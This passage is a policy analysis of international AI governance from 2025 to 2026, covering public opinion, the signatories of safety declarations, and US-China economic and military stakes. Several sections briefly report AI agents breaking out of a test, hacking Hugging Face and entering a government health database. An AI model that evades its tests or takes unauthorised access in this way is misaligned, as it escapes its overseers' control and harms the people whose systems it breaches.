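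Distrust between the United States and China, the two producer states, would make it harder to win public support for a treaty. Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* reports matching surveys in both countries. On AI governance, people in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least. Those who supported international cooperation, or thought AI was good for society, had more trust even in the rival. People who are optimistic about AI may therefore be easier to persuade to support a treaty with the rival country than people who fear AI.

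Neither experiment gave participants the option of halting AI development, so the results are weak evidence of support for a pause. A preference for "safety" could mean anything from wanting a warning label to wanting a ban on larger models. There is plenty of evidence that people want domestic rules. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). But someone who wants American companies to test their models may not want to let Chinese inspectors check them, or to stop training new models and rely on China to do the same.

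Most surveys also don't mention what a country might lose in growth, jobs or military strength by adopting strict AI rules, so people can support the rules without considering those losses. *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a survey experiment in six countries in 2024, found that arguments about the drawbacks of regulation could change people's support for it, as could arguments about the risks of AI. Voters would hear both kinds of argument in a treaty campaign. Support may fall from the high levels in current surveys once companies and opposition parties argue that a pause would help a rival country.

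### Whether governments listen

American policy suggests that a government can ignore public opinion on AI for some time. Americans strongly preferred safety to innovation in December 2025, but American policy favours innovation and leaves much to companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* judges the American approach to be the furthest from what people want among the major powers, and the European Union's to be the closest. European governments could be following their voters, but Europeans may instead have come to like the rules they already have.

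Gallego and colleagues think public opinion may have only a minor influence on international AI agreements, though it could sometimes limit what governments can accept. The attitudes of the well-off may help explain the gap between public opinion and policy, because ministers, senior officials and company executives mostly belong to the educated, high-earning group that cares less about putting safety first.

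In Public First's survey, just over a third of people named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named immigration or energy security. If that concern starts to decide elections, politicians will have to respond, but the North American evidence suggests that retraining would please more voters than a treaty would.

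## Which countries signed AI safety texts in 2025 and 2026

Twenty-four countries signed at least one of two texts on the dangers of advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. The United States and China, the two producer states, signed neither. Among other countries, those that signed and those that didn't differ little in their expected gains from AI. A country's closeness to the organisers is a better predictor of whether it signed. But none of the texts is binding and signing required almost nothing of most governments, so the lists can't show who would accept a more demanding agreement.

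### The turn towards prosperity in 2025

Governments at a summit in Paris signed a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence on 11 February 2025. They called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", according to DW (2025). The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories, including bodies such as the European Union. China signed, as did India, which hosted the summit with France. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

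Signing this statement is weak evidence of a government's interest in safety, and a count of signatures would treat the British and American refusals alike even though their objections were almost opposite. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. The British government also complained that the statement contained too little on global governance, while US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation.

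In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). They promised to speed up the adoption of AI, find enough energy for it and help small businesses use it. Two years earlier, the G7 had drawn up a code of conduct for AI developers that included tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Britain and the United States also removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025.

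Kraus attributes the change mainly to the Trump administration, but also to competition with China, lobbying by technology companies and growing evidence that AI was profitable. The last two causes are economic, and the American and French cases help show how much they mattered.

The United States changed its position after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. In 2024 the Biden administration introduced the first major resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, which all 193 members supported, and was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty. By February 2025 the Trump administration was refusing to sign a much vaguer text. American companies and workers had much the same stake in AI in both years, so economic exposure can't explain the reversal. It may explain some of the terms the United States sought, because even Biden's negotiators wanted the Council of Europe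 treaty to exempt private companies.

France provides better evidence for economic interest. In 2022 it proposed that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and arguing for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete. In between, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the costs of the act "could kill Mistral". Donald Trump was out of office at the time, so his influence can't explain the change.

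The French government turned against a binding rule soon after France gained a company that the rule would burden. But other factors could also have contributed to the change. ChatGPT came out during the same 18 months and made governments worry about falling behind, much wealthier companies were also lobbying, and President Macron had supported start-ups since his election in 2017.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

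Within a year, the G7 was discussing the dangers of AI again. At Evian in France in June 2026, its leaders pledged to coordinate more closely on both the risks and the opportunities of frontier AI, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. A week earlier, the American government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Newsday reported that Macron welcomed the sign that the American government recognised the danger, but called the order "strictly nationalist". He urged the G7 to regulate such models together and expected progress on wider access to them. Countries that don't build the leading models may want joint rules partly so that they can keep using them.

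Then came a series of incidents. In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September, as leaders gathered at the UN in New York, Norway and Finland published a statement in response to such events. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories made three requests:

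- Companies should test models before release, with testing made mandatory, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI passes certain thresholds of capability.

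The first two requests fall under shared testing and reporting, the least demanding kind of agreement. The third could lead to binding limits, but the signatories asked only to explore it.

The Finnish list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two names on it because its president and prime minister both signed. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, and Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, gives 22. The list was open to new names, so some of the difference may come from additions. The original 20 countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

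Few of these countries would bear much of the burden of the measures they requested. Canada and Germany have AI developers, such as Cohere and Black Forest Labs, but none of the 20 has a company building the most capable models, so mandatory testing would fall mostly on American and Chinese firms. The signatories also wanted better oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This fits the hypothesis that dependent states will favour a UN body and ask for a share of the technology's benefits.

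### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. Some of them signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. The governments promised shared testing, incident warnings and secure channels for whistleblowers. They also recognised a need for laws that make clear who is responsible if AI causes large-scale damage, including in another country.

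Developers made some of the most specific promises, agreeing to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut the models down, including during training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. According to Stanciuc, there are no shared limits on risk, so a company can keep every promise and still train any model it wants.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The version that Government.nl published a day later adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also includes verification among the urgent priorities, which the same sentence in the Canadian version does not. This overnight change suggests that the declaration carries little legal weight, because governments negotiating a treaty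 would have fought over that word.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. The administration may have worried about what the text would lead to. The signatories agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help, and seven weeks earlier President Trump had told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The administration was probably not trying to protect American companies from the cost of the text itself, because three of the biggest had just accepted it.

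### Economic stakes beside the signatures

The table shows which countries signed the two texts of autumn 2026, alongside the IMF's high estimate of what AI will add to output in ten years. The IMF simulated groups of countries, so each figure is for the country's group. The table leaves out the 2025 statement, which contained little about safety, and the text of the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

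| | Producer state | Predicted gain | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | 5.4% | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | 4.7% | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | 4.7% | No | Yes |
| Germany | No | 4.4% | Yes | No |
| Denmark | No | 4.4% | Yes | No |
| France | No | 4.4% | No | Yes |
| Finland | No | 4.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | No | 4.4% | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | 3.5% | No | No |
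| Bahrain | No | 3.2% | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | 3.2% | Yes | No |
| India | No | 3.0% | No | No |
| Sierra Leone | No | 2.7% | No | Yes |

Predicted gains do not account for which texts these countries signed. Among governments with a predicted gain of 4.4 per cent, some signed both texts, some signed only the Call and some signed only the declaration. The rest of the EU has the same predicted gain, but most of its members signed neither. Preparedness does not account for the pattern either. Singapore and Denmark signed the Call, while the United States, which is almost as well prepared, did not.

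The OECD and Harvard simulation gives separate results for each country, which allows a slightly finer test. The countries that gain most include Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States, Israel, South Korea, Ireland and Sweden, and of these only Ireland signed either text. Mexico, Colombia, Indonesia and South Africa are near the bottom, and only South Africa signed. That is one in seven of the likely winners and one in four of those that gain least, but the order would reverse if one more winner, such as Sweden, had signed.

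Whether a country is a producer state separates signers from non-signers in the table better, since neither the United States nor China signed anything. But most other countries didn't sign either. If the 24 signers had been drawn at random from the UN's 193 members, any two particular countries would both have been left out about 77 per cent of the time.

The American absence is more significant when the United States is compared with similar countries, because every other G7 member except Italy signed at least one text. China's absence is less unusual, because Brazil, India, Indonesia and Russia also signed neither. China had signed the 2025 statement, but this shows only that it was willing to endorse a text that required almost nothing of its signatories.

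Countries that supply the hardware for AI were also divided. South Korea, where chips make up half of exports, signed neither text, while the Netherlands, where ASML is based, signed both. We can't infer anything from Taiwan's absence, because it is not a UN member and other governments seldom invite it to sign such statements. Neither text would reduce the number of chips that companies buy, so South Korea had no obvious reason to refuse to sign in order to protect its exports.

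### Countries that signed one text and not the other

If a country signed one of the September and November texts and refused the other, the reason must be the texts themselves, politics or who asked it to sign, because a country's economy changes little in seven weeks.

Nineteen countries signed only one of the two texts. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the declaration but not the Call, while 15 countries, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, signed the Call but were not on the Dutch list for the declaration. If the Call is the more demanding text, because it mentions mandatory testing and a possible international institution, then a government worried about cost should sign the declaration and avoid the Call. Four of the 19 countries fit that prediction and 15 contradict it.

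The declaration could also be ranked as the more demanding text, because its signatories made promises of their own, whereas the leaders who signed the Call mostly made requests of others. On that ranking, the 15 countries chose the less demanding text. But it seems unlikely that Germany stayed out to avoid publishing test results. Many of the 15 may not have been invited, or may not have got round to signing, as the Dutch list was only a day old.

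Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called France's absence from the September list particularly visible, but warned that not signing is different from opposing the principle. France's actions that week support that distinction. Macron pressed for stronger controls at the General Assembly, and two days after the Call, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

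Mistral's interests could explain why France preferred its own text. The Call mentions mandatory testing, while developers who sign the declaration, as Mistral did, agree to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". But national pride would also explain the choice, since France hosted the launches of both texts it signed and had no part in launching the Call.

The United Kingdom refused to sign the February 2025 statement, stayed off the Call, and then signed the Paris Declaration. Its workforce was just as exposed to AI throughout. The content of the texts fits these decisions better than Britain's diplomatic ambitions do. Britain had complained that the 2025 statement contained too little on governance, and the declaration is far more specific about testing and reporting. Britain also changed prime minister, and Andy Burnham said in the week of the Call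 that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. That ambition might have kept Britain off the Call, since Washington and Beijing had not joined it, but this explanation looks weaker now that Britain has signed the declaration, which they had not joined either.

Japan may also have found the declaration easier to accept because it lists the Hiroshima process, which Japan launched as G7 chair in 2023, among the efforts that laid the groundwork. The Call does not mention the process by name.

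### Allies, incidents and invitations

Many of America's allies signed AI safety texts in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that smaller countries do not always follow their allies on AI. Eleven of the 20 countries behind the Call are members of NATO, as are six of the nine behind the declaration. Japan and Australia, which also have defence treaties with the United States, each signed one of the two texts. The alliance may still have discouraged some countries, since America's other 20 NATO partners did not sign the Call. But allies evidently felt free to sign a non-binding text that Washington disliked. A treaty that restricted American companies would put them under much more pressure.

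The timing suggests that fear played a larger part. By late September, two months after the Hugging Face attack in July, the leaders of countries as economically different as Norway, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore had signed the same text. They referred directly to AI systems that had evaded tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's debate raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

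Geography explains fairly well which governments signed the Call. Alarm about AI can't, because they all read the same news. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries signed, including Norway and Finland, which organised it. Excluding those two, four of the remaining six signed, compared with 14 of the other 185 UN members, or fewer than one in 13.

Economic interest might still explain why Sweden was one of the two Nordic and Baltic countries that did not sign. Sweden is among the likely winners from AI in the OECD and Harvard simulation, and in 2025 its prime minister called for a pause in introducing the EU's AI rules. But Denmark has a similar economy and signed. It seems more likely that Finnish and Norwegian officials approached the governments they knew best, and that leaders usually agree when a friendly neighbour asks them to sign a harmless text.

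The signature lists therefore measure diplomatic networks at least as much as national preferences. EU members were about four times as likely to sign the Call as other UN members (eight of 27, compared with 12 of 166), probably because of who organised the text. EU countries also expect larger gains from AI than most of the world, so a simple correlation would misleadingly suggest that expected gains make countries more willing to sign.

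### What larger samples could show

UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN report that counted participation more broadly. The report found that 118 countries had taken part in no major AI governance initiative, while seven, all of them developed, had taken part in every one. That leaves 68 countries that had taken part in some. Participation was more common among rich countries, which also have more workers exposed to AI.

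The count of signatories does not establish that exposure causes participation. Several of the main initiatives began in clubs of rich countries, so a government in Africa or central Asia often had nothing to join. Rich countries also have more officials who can follow technical negotiations. The count is therefore little evidence of what the absent governments would have accepted.

The 2026 signatures provide too few cases to test all the plausible explanations together statistically. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome for every explanation tested. With 24 signing countries, a researcher could test about two explanations at once, but at least six are plausible: income, exposure, preparedness, alliances, closeness to the organisers and having a leading AI company. Several of these are correlated, which makes their effects harder to separate. Having a leading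 AI company varies too little to test, because only two countries have one.

UN speeches would make better data in one respect, because every member state can speak without an invitation from Finland or France. A researcher could record whether each of the 128 speakers who raised AI in 2026 wanted binding rules, a UN institution, access to technology or no international governance at all. Comparing those positions with each country's economic stakes would give many more cases and more varied answers than a list of signatures. Counting mentions alone would be no use, since Trump raised AI in order to reject global rules. Speeches also commit governments to even less than signatures do, so the results would show what governments like to say in public.

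Votes on a text that imposed real economic costs would be better evidence of how economic exposure affects a country's willingness to join. France reversed its position on the AI Act when it faced a binding rule and had a company to protect, and its government openly argued from economic interest. None of the governments that signed in 2026 has had to choose between a binding international rule and protecting a domestic company.

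### British and European plans for an agreement

Britain may be the first to put an agreement to governments that have so far stayed away. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, and wants to bring international AI standards there. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and South Korea, none of which signed either of the autumn texts. The group normally decides by consensus, so any of them could block a text or insist on a weaker one.

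British motives for the plan are mixed. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate more closely on AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing power and defence as well as AI security and international governance. A country with a large, exposed finance industry and no frontier developer has an economic reason to want dependable access to AI and a say in its rules. But Britain also hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, when concern about catastrophe was prominent, so its interest in a global agreement may not be economic.

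The UN may add to the pressure on the G20. In late November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a way to handle the dangers of AI that includes every country (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Most of that year falls within Britain's G20 presidency.

Some EU ministers also want a global pact. *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), a summary on the Belarusian news site Charter 97, reports that they spoke to Politico after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a new warning on 1 December 2026. Hungary's technology minister said the EU should take a common position and initiate an international agreement. In October his government had proposed giving independent experts access to the laboratories that build frontier models. The French digital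 minister wanted Europe to do more to shape international rules, and her Estonian counterpart said that AI propaganda and autonomous weapons required a global response.

Hungary had signed neither of the autumn texts, yet its minister made the clearest demand for an agreement. This is another reason not to treat a missing signature as opposition. The ministers also wanted different measures. Poland's representative, for example, stressed that laws were not enough and Europe also needed investment and automatic defences against cyberattacks. These would protect Europeans without restraining any developer.

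Amodei's proposals would burden developers more than anything in the 2026 texts. He suggested compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, limits on using AI to build better AI, and a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days for safety checks after a company trains a new frontier model. If the EU put such a pause into a draft agreement and applied it to European developers too, Mistral might have to hold back its best models for up to three months. France would then face much the same choice as in 2023, when it sided with Mistral.

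## The United States and China, which build the leading models

The United States and China have the most money at stake in building advanced AI, and neither signed the September call for controls on it. During 2026, however, they agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Alarm about new models is a better explanation than economic interest for why they began to talk. It is harder to tell whether money or military rivalry has kept them from limiting what their companies may build, because American leaders usually mention both.

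### What the United States could gain or lose

Investors expect enormous profits from American AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic alone was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion as it prepared to go public, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The benefits to the wider economy are less visible so far. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI had not really begun to appear. But the Council on Foreign Relations cites Anthropic's estimate that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual American labour productivity growth over a decade.

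American companies also lead in foreign markets, though they could lose that position quickly. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese share of visits to the major chatbot sites rose by 10 percentage points in two months, to 13 per cent, then settled at about 6 per cent.

Some American workers may already be losing work to AI. Employment in computer systems design and related services has fallen by 5 per cent since late 2022, while total employment has grown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within four or five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. If he is right, the United States has an economic reason to slow AI development as well as one to speed it up.

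AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and the chance that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

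The fall in share prices could push American policy either way. Lower expected profits make it less costly to comply with a limit on AI, but a government that fears a market crash has more reason to avoid alarming investors. Over the next two weeks, the administration continued the talks with China it had planned before the fall and proposed no limits on American developers. The fall is therefore weak evidence of how much economic interest matters.

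### The argument that treaties would surrender a lead

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States should refuse binding agreements. They expect the country to receive the largest share of AI's benefits because it leads in developing it, and they consider that lead essential to national security. Many of the governments asking for rules do not build AI themselves, and McBride and Thierer suspect them of wanting to hold America back.

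McBride and Thierer also doubt that a treaty could work. Nuclear inspectors had a clear goal and could look for rare materials and large equipment. With AI, people disagree even within one country about what a safe model is. Inspectors would also need deep access to models, data and code, which companies would be unlikely to grant. McBride and Thierer expect authoritarian governments to cheat, so the United States would restrain itself while its rivals caught up or overtook it. They support dialogue but consider binding limits foolish.

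Their conclusion holds only if a treaty would restrain the United States more than China. An agreement that halted AI development in both countries would preserve the American lead, provided that inspectors could detect cheating. Monitoring chips, as Belfield proposes, would require less access to company secrets than inspecting models. They also cited China's refusal to sign a non-binding text on military AI, but that evidence is weaker now that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump have agreed on a principle for military AI, which they did in November 2026. Their doubts about verification are harder to answer, since the two countries have not announced any inspections.

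Trump put the commercial part of this argument more bluntly on 29 September 2026, when he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. "We're leading now over China and everyone else," he said, and he wanted to keep it that way. The day before, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium, saying the country would "lose the race to China".

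Trump has also called fears that AI threatens humanity a "hoax". This view would make the United States a dragger in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory. But his administration does not treat new models as harmless. In June he signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government review, up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

American voters are more cautious than their president. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73 per cent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Senate negotiations over a bipartisan law had stalled by the end of that month.

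### Agreements the United States does sign

The United States readily signs international AI texts that support its industry. In June 2026 the State Department published a list of nearly three dozen countries that had promised to favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The promise is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) records that the initiative's main declaration had seven signatories in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026.

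In mid-November, days before Trump met Xi in China, a smaller group went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) describes it as an effort to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks that face risks involving China. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports ten signatories instead of nine. An American official expected Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week.

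The signatories had both military and commercial aims. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) reports that they promised to guard AI technology that could give a hostile country a large military or intelligence advantage if stolen or illegally acquired. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, they will also set up working groups, whose tasks include creating economic centres to attract investment in AI. The declaration describes economic security as the foundation of national security, so the two motives are nearly impossible to separate in this case.

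The San Francisco Declaration restricts who can obtain AI technology but not how dangerous a model the signatories' own companies may build, so it is not a safety agreement. Four of America's eight partners (Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates) had also signed one of the autumn's two safety texts, so governments can evidently support both kinds of agreement.

### What China could gain or lose

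China's largest expected gain comes from using AI throughout its economy. The government wants to double GDP per person between 2020 and 2035. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that this would require the economy to grow by an average of nearly 4.2 per cent a year from 2026, while the workforce shrinks. AI is one of the few ways to produce more with fewer workers. In the IMF's high case, AI would add about a third of a percentage point to growth each year, or a twelfth of the growth China needs. In the OECD and Harvard simulation, it would supply between a tenth and a quarter of the needed growth if Chinese firms use AI as widely as surveys suggest.

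China's economic stake in AI is hard to judge from investment figures. Private investors put only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI in 2024, but the government spent an estimated $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together. AI's share of that total is unclear. Chinese developers also give away many of their models, which spreads them quickly but brings in less revenue than selling access would.

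Job losses from AI might be less of a problem for China than for the United States, because a smaller share of China's workers have jobs exposed to AI and its workforce is already shrinking. The Chinese government has also worked hard to make new technology popular, with exhibitions and robot-fighting tournaments. It does not face competitive elections in which worried workers could vote against its AI policy.

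China's main economic problem in AI is a shortage of computing power. American export controls block the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and the lack of them has slowed its training of frontier models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, as saying that the best chip China can buy under licence is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own chips. On 16 November the American government tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

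China's shortage of chips affects which agreements it could accept. A limit on very large training runs might hurt China less than the United States, because Chinese companies have fewer chips to train with and could still spread existing models through factories and offices. But the same limit could leave China permanently behind. An agreement that restricted the supply of chips would be worse for China, because it would give international approval to the controls China wants removed.

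### China's stated reasons and its new organisation

Xi talks about AI safety more favourably than Trump. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that countries should keep AI "always under human control". Hours earlier, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's.

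Xi's statement did not commit China to anything specific, and Chinese commentators attach conditions to cooperation. Chen, one of them, told Asia Times that China's real concerns were access to technology and easier export controls, and that Washington would not compromise on either. He accused the United States of promoting global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, was more hopeful, arguing in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries could cooperate on practical safety measures while still competing.

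China has also set up its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, but no major Western democracy. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI.

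*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes China's offer to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China's offer would benefit it economically, since more countries might adopt Chinese models and oppose American chip controls, and would also increase its political influence. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, an analysis of the two countries' July 2025 AI plans, argues that China treats AI as "geopolitical infrastructure" while the United States treats it as an economic engine and a pillar of national security.

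China's interests therefore favour an organisation that gives members a say in the rules and access to technology, and China founded WAICO to do this. China's membership is weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own developers, because WAICO's stated aims do not require any.

Under the race model, a clear leader has more reason to pause than the country behind it, yet the United States rejects limits most openly. One explanation is that American officials do not think their lead is safe. Around 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations, compared with 32 per cent for American ones. Another explanation is that a country which is behind loses little by praising safety while its rival is certain to refuse an agreement.

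### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI then stopped until Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a new dialogue.

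They took the next step at their Washington summit in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports three outcomes from the White House's summary:

- The two governments would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.
- Officials would discuss its risks and benefits in a regular dialogue, with the next meeting by November.
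- A direct channel would let each government contact the other about AI incidents.

The White House did not explain which incidents would be serious enough to report or how much each government would have to tell the other. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), China also announced the channel and the dialogue, along with a plan to improve communication between the two militaries in a crisis. Many economic questions remained open. The leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, and Xi did not get looser chip controls, one of his main requests.

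Before the next summit, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports Xi's calls for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for human control of AI, but does not report the military agreement.

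These safety agreements are all of the least demanding kind, except the military promise, which has no announced means of verification. American and Chinese companies can train and sell the same models as before. The agreements might still prevent a disaster, for example if one government warned the other that an AI system had escaped its developer's control. But they aren't evidence that either government would give up income for safety.

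### AI companies and slower development

DuPont came to support limits on CFCs partly because it expected to profit from the replacements, and some critics suspect AI companies have a similar motive. On 23 September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Amodei proposed starting with promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's promises and build a global alert system. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

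Roytburg objects that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the demands for extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace. Such rules would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. They could also hurt developers that publish their models for anyone to download, as many Chinese companies do, because nobody can recall or closely monitor a model once it is public. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models. If governments came to regard closed models as the only safe kind, the two companies would gain something like the protected market that DuPont wanted for its new chemicals.

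Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council a practical reason to resist this outcome. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. He argued that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Delangue also has a commercial interest in this position, because Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

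The DuPont comparison fits testing rules much better than it fits slower development, which would give the leading companies' competitors time to catch up. The mandatory pause that Amodei proposed in December would directly restrict his own company. Mark Zuckerberg publicly disagreed with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in the week of the Security Council meeting, although his company, Meta, trails theirs and we would expect it, on commercial grounds, to be keener on slowing down.

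Slower development could still be profitable if every company had to slow down together. Developers would spend less on competing to be first, while customers continued to buy existing models. A reputation for caution may also attract customers. But the valuation Anthropic was seeking depends on rapid growth, so its leader had strong reasons not to recommend limiting it. The company's share prospectus also warned that AI could endanger humanity. That warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than the proposed pause, because companies routinely disclose risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

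The AI companies' requests for shared rules have affected American policy less than DuPont's decision to stop opposing controls on CFCs did. The American government already wanted those controls when DuPont changed its position, whereas Trump rejected joint governance of AI with China six days after Amodei and Altman asked for shared rules. The alert channel resembles one of Amodei's proposals, but Bessent had raised the idea with Chinese officials before the Security Council met, and the two governments had been discussing an emergency channel since May. Company support may matter more under a president who already wants limits.

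### Which motive explains which decision

The table gives a judgement of whether each motive could explain a decision without help from the others.

| Decision | Economic interest | Military rivalry | Perceived danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump refuses to govern AI jointly with China | Yes | Yes | No |
| The United States withholds its best chips from China | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| The United States lets China buy the H200 | Yes | No | No |
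| Nine governments agree to protect AI supply networks | Yes | Yes | No |
| China founds WAICO | Yes | Partly | No |
| The Trump administration revives AI talks with China | No | No | Yes |
| Trump and Xi want humans involved in military decisions | No | Partly | Yes |

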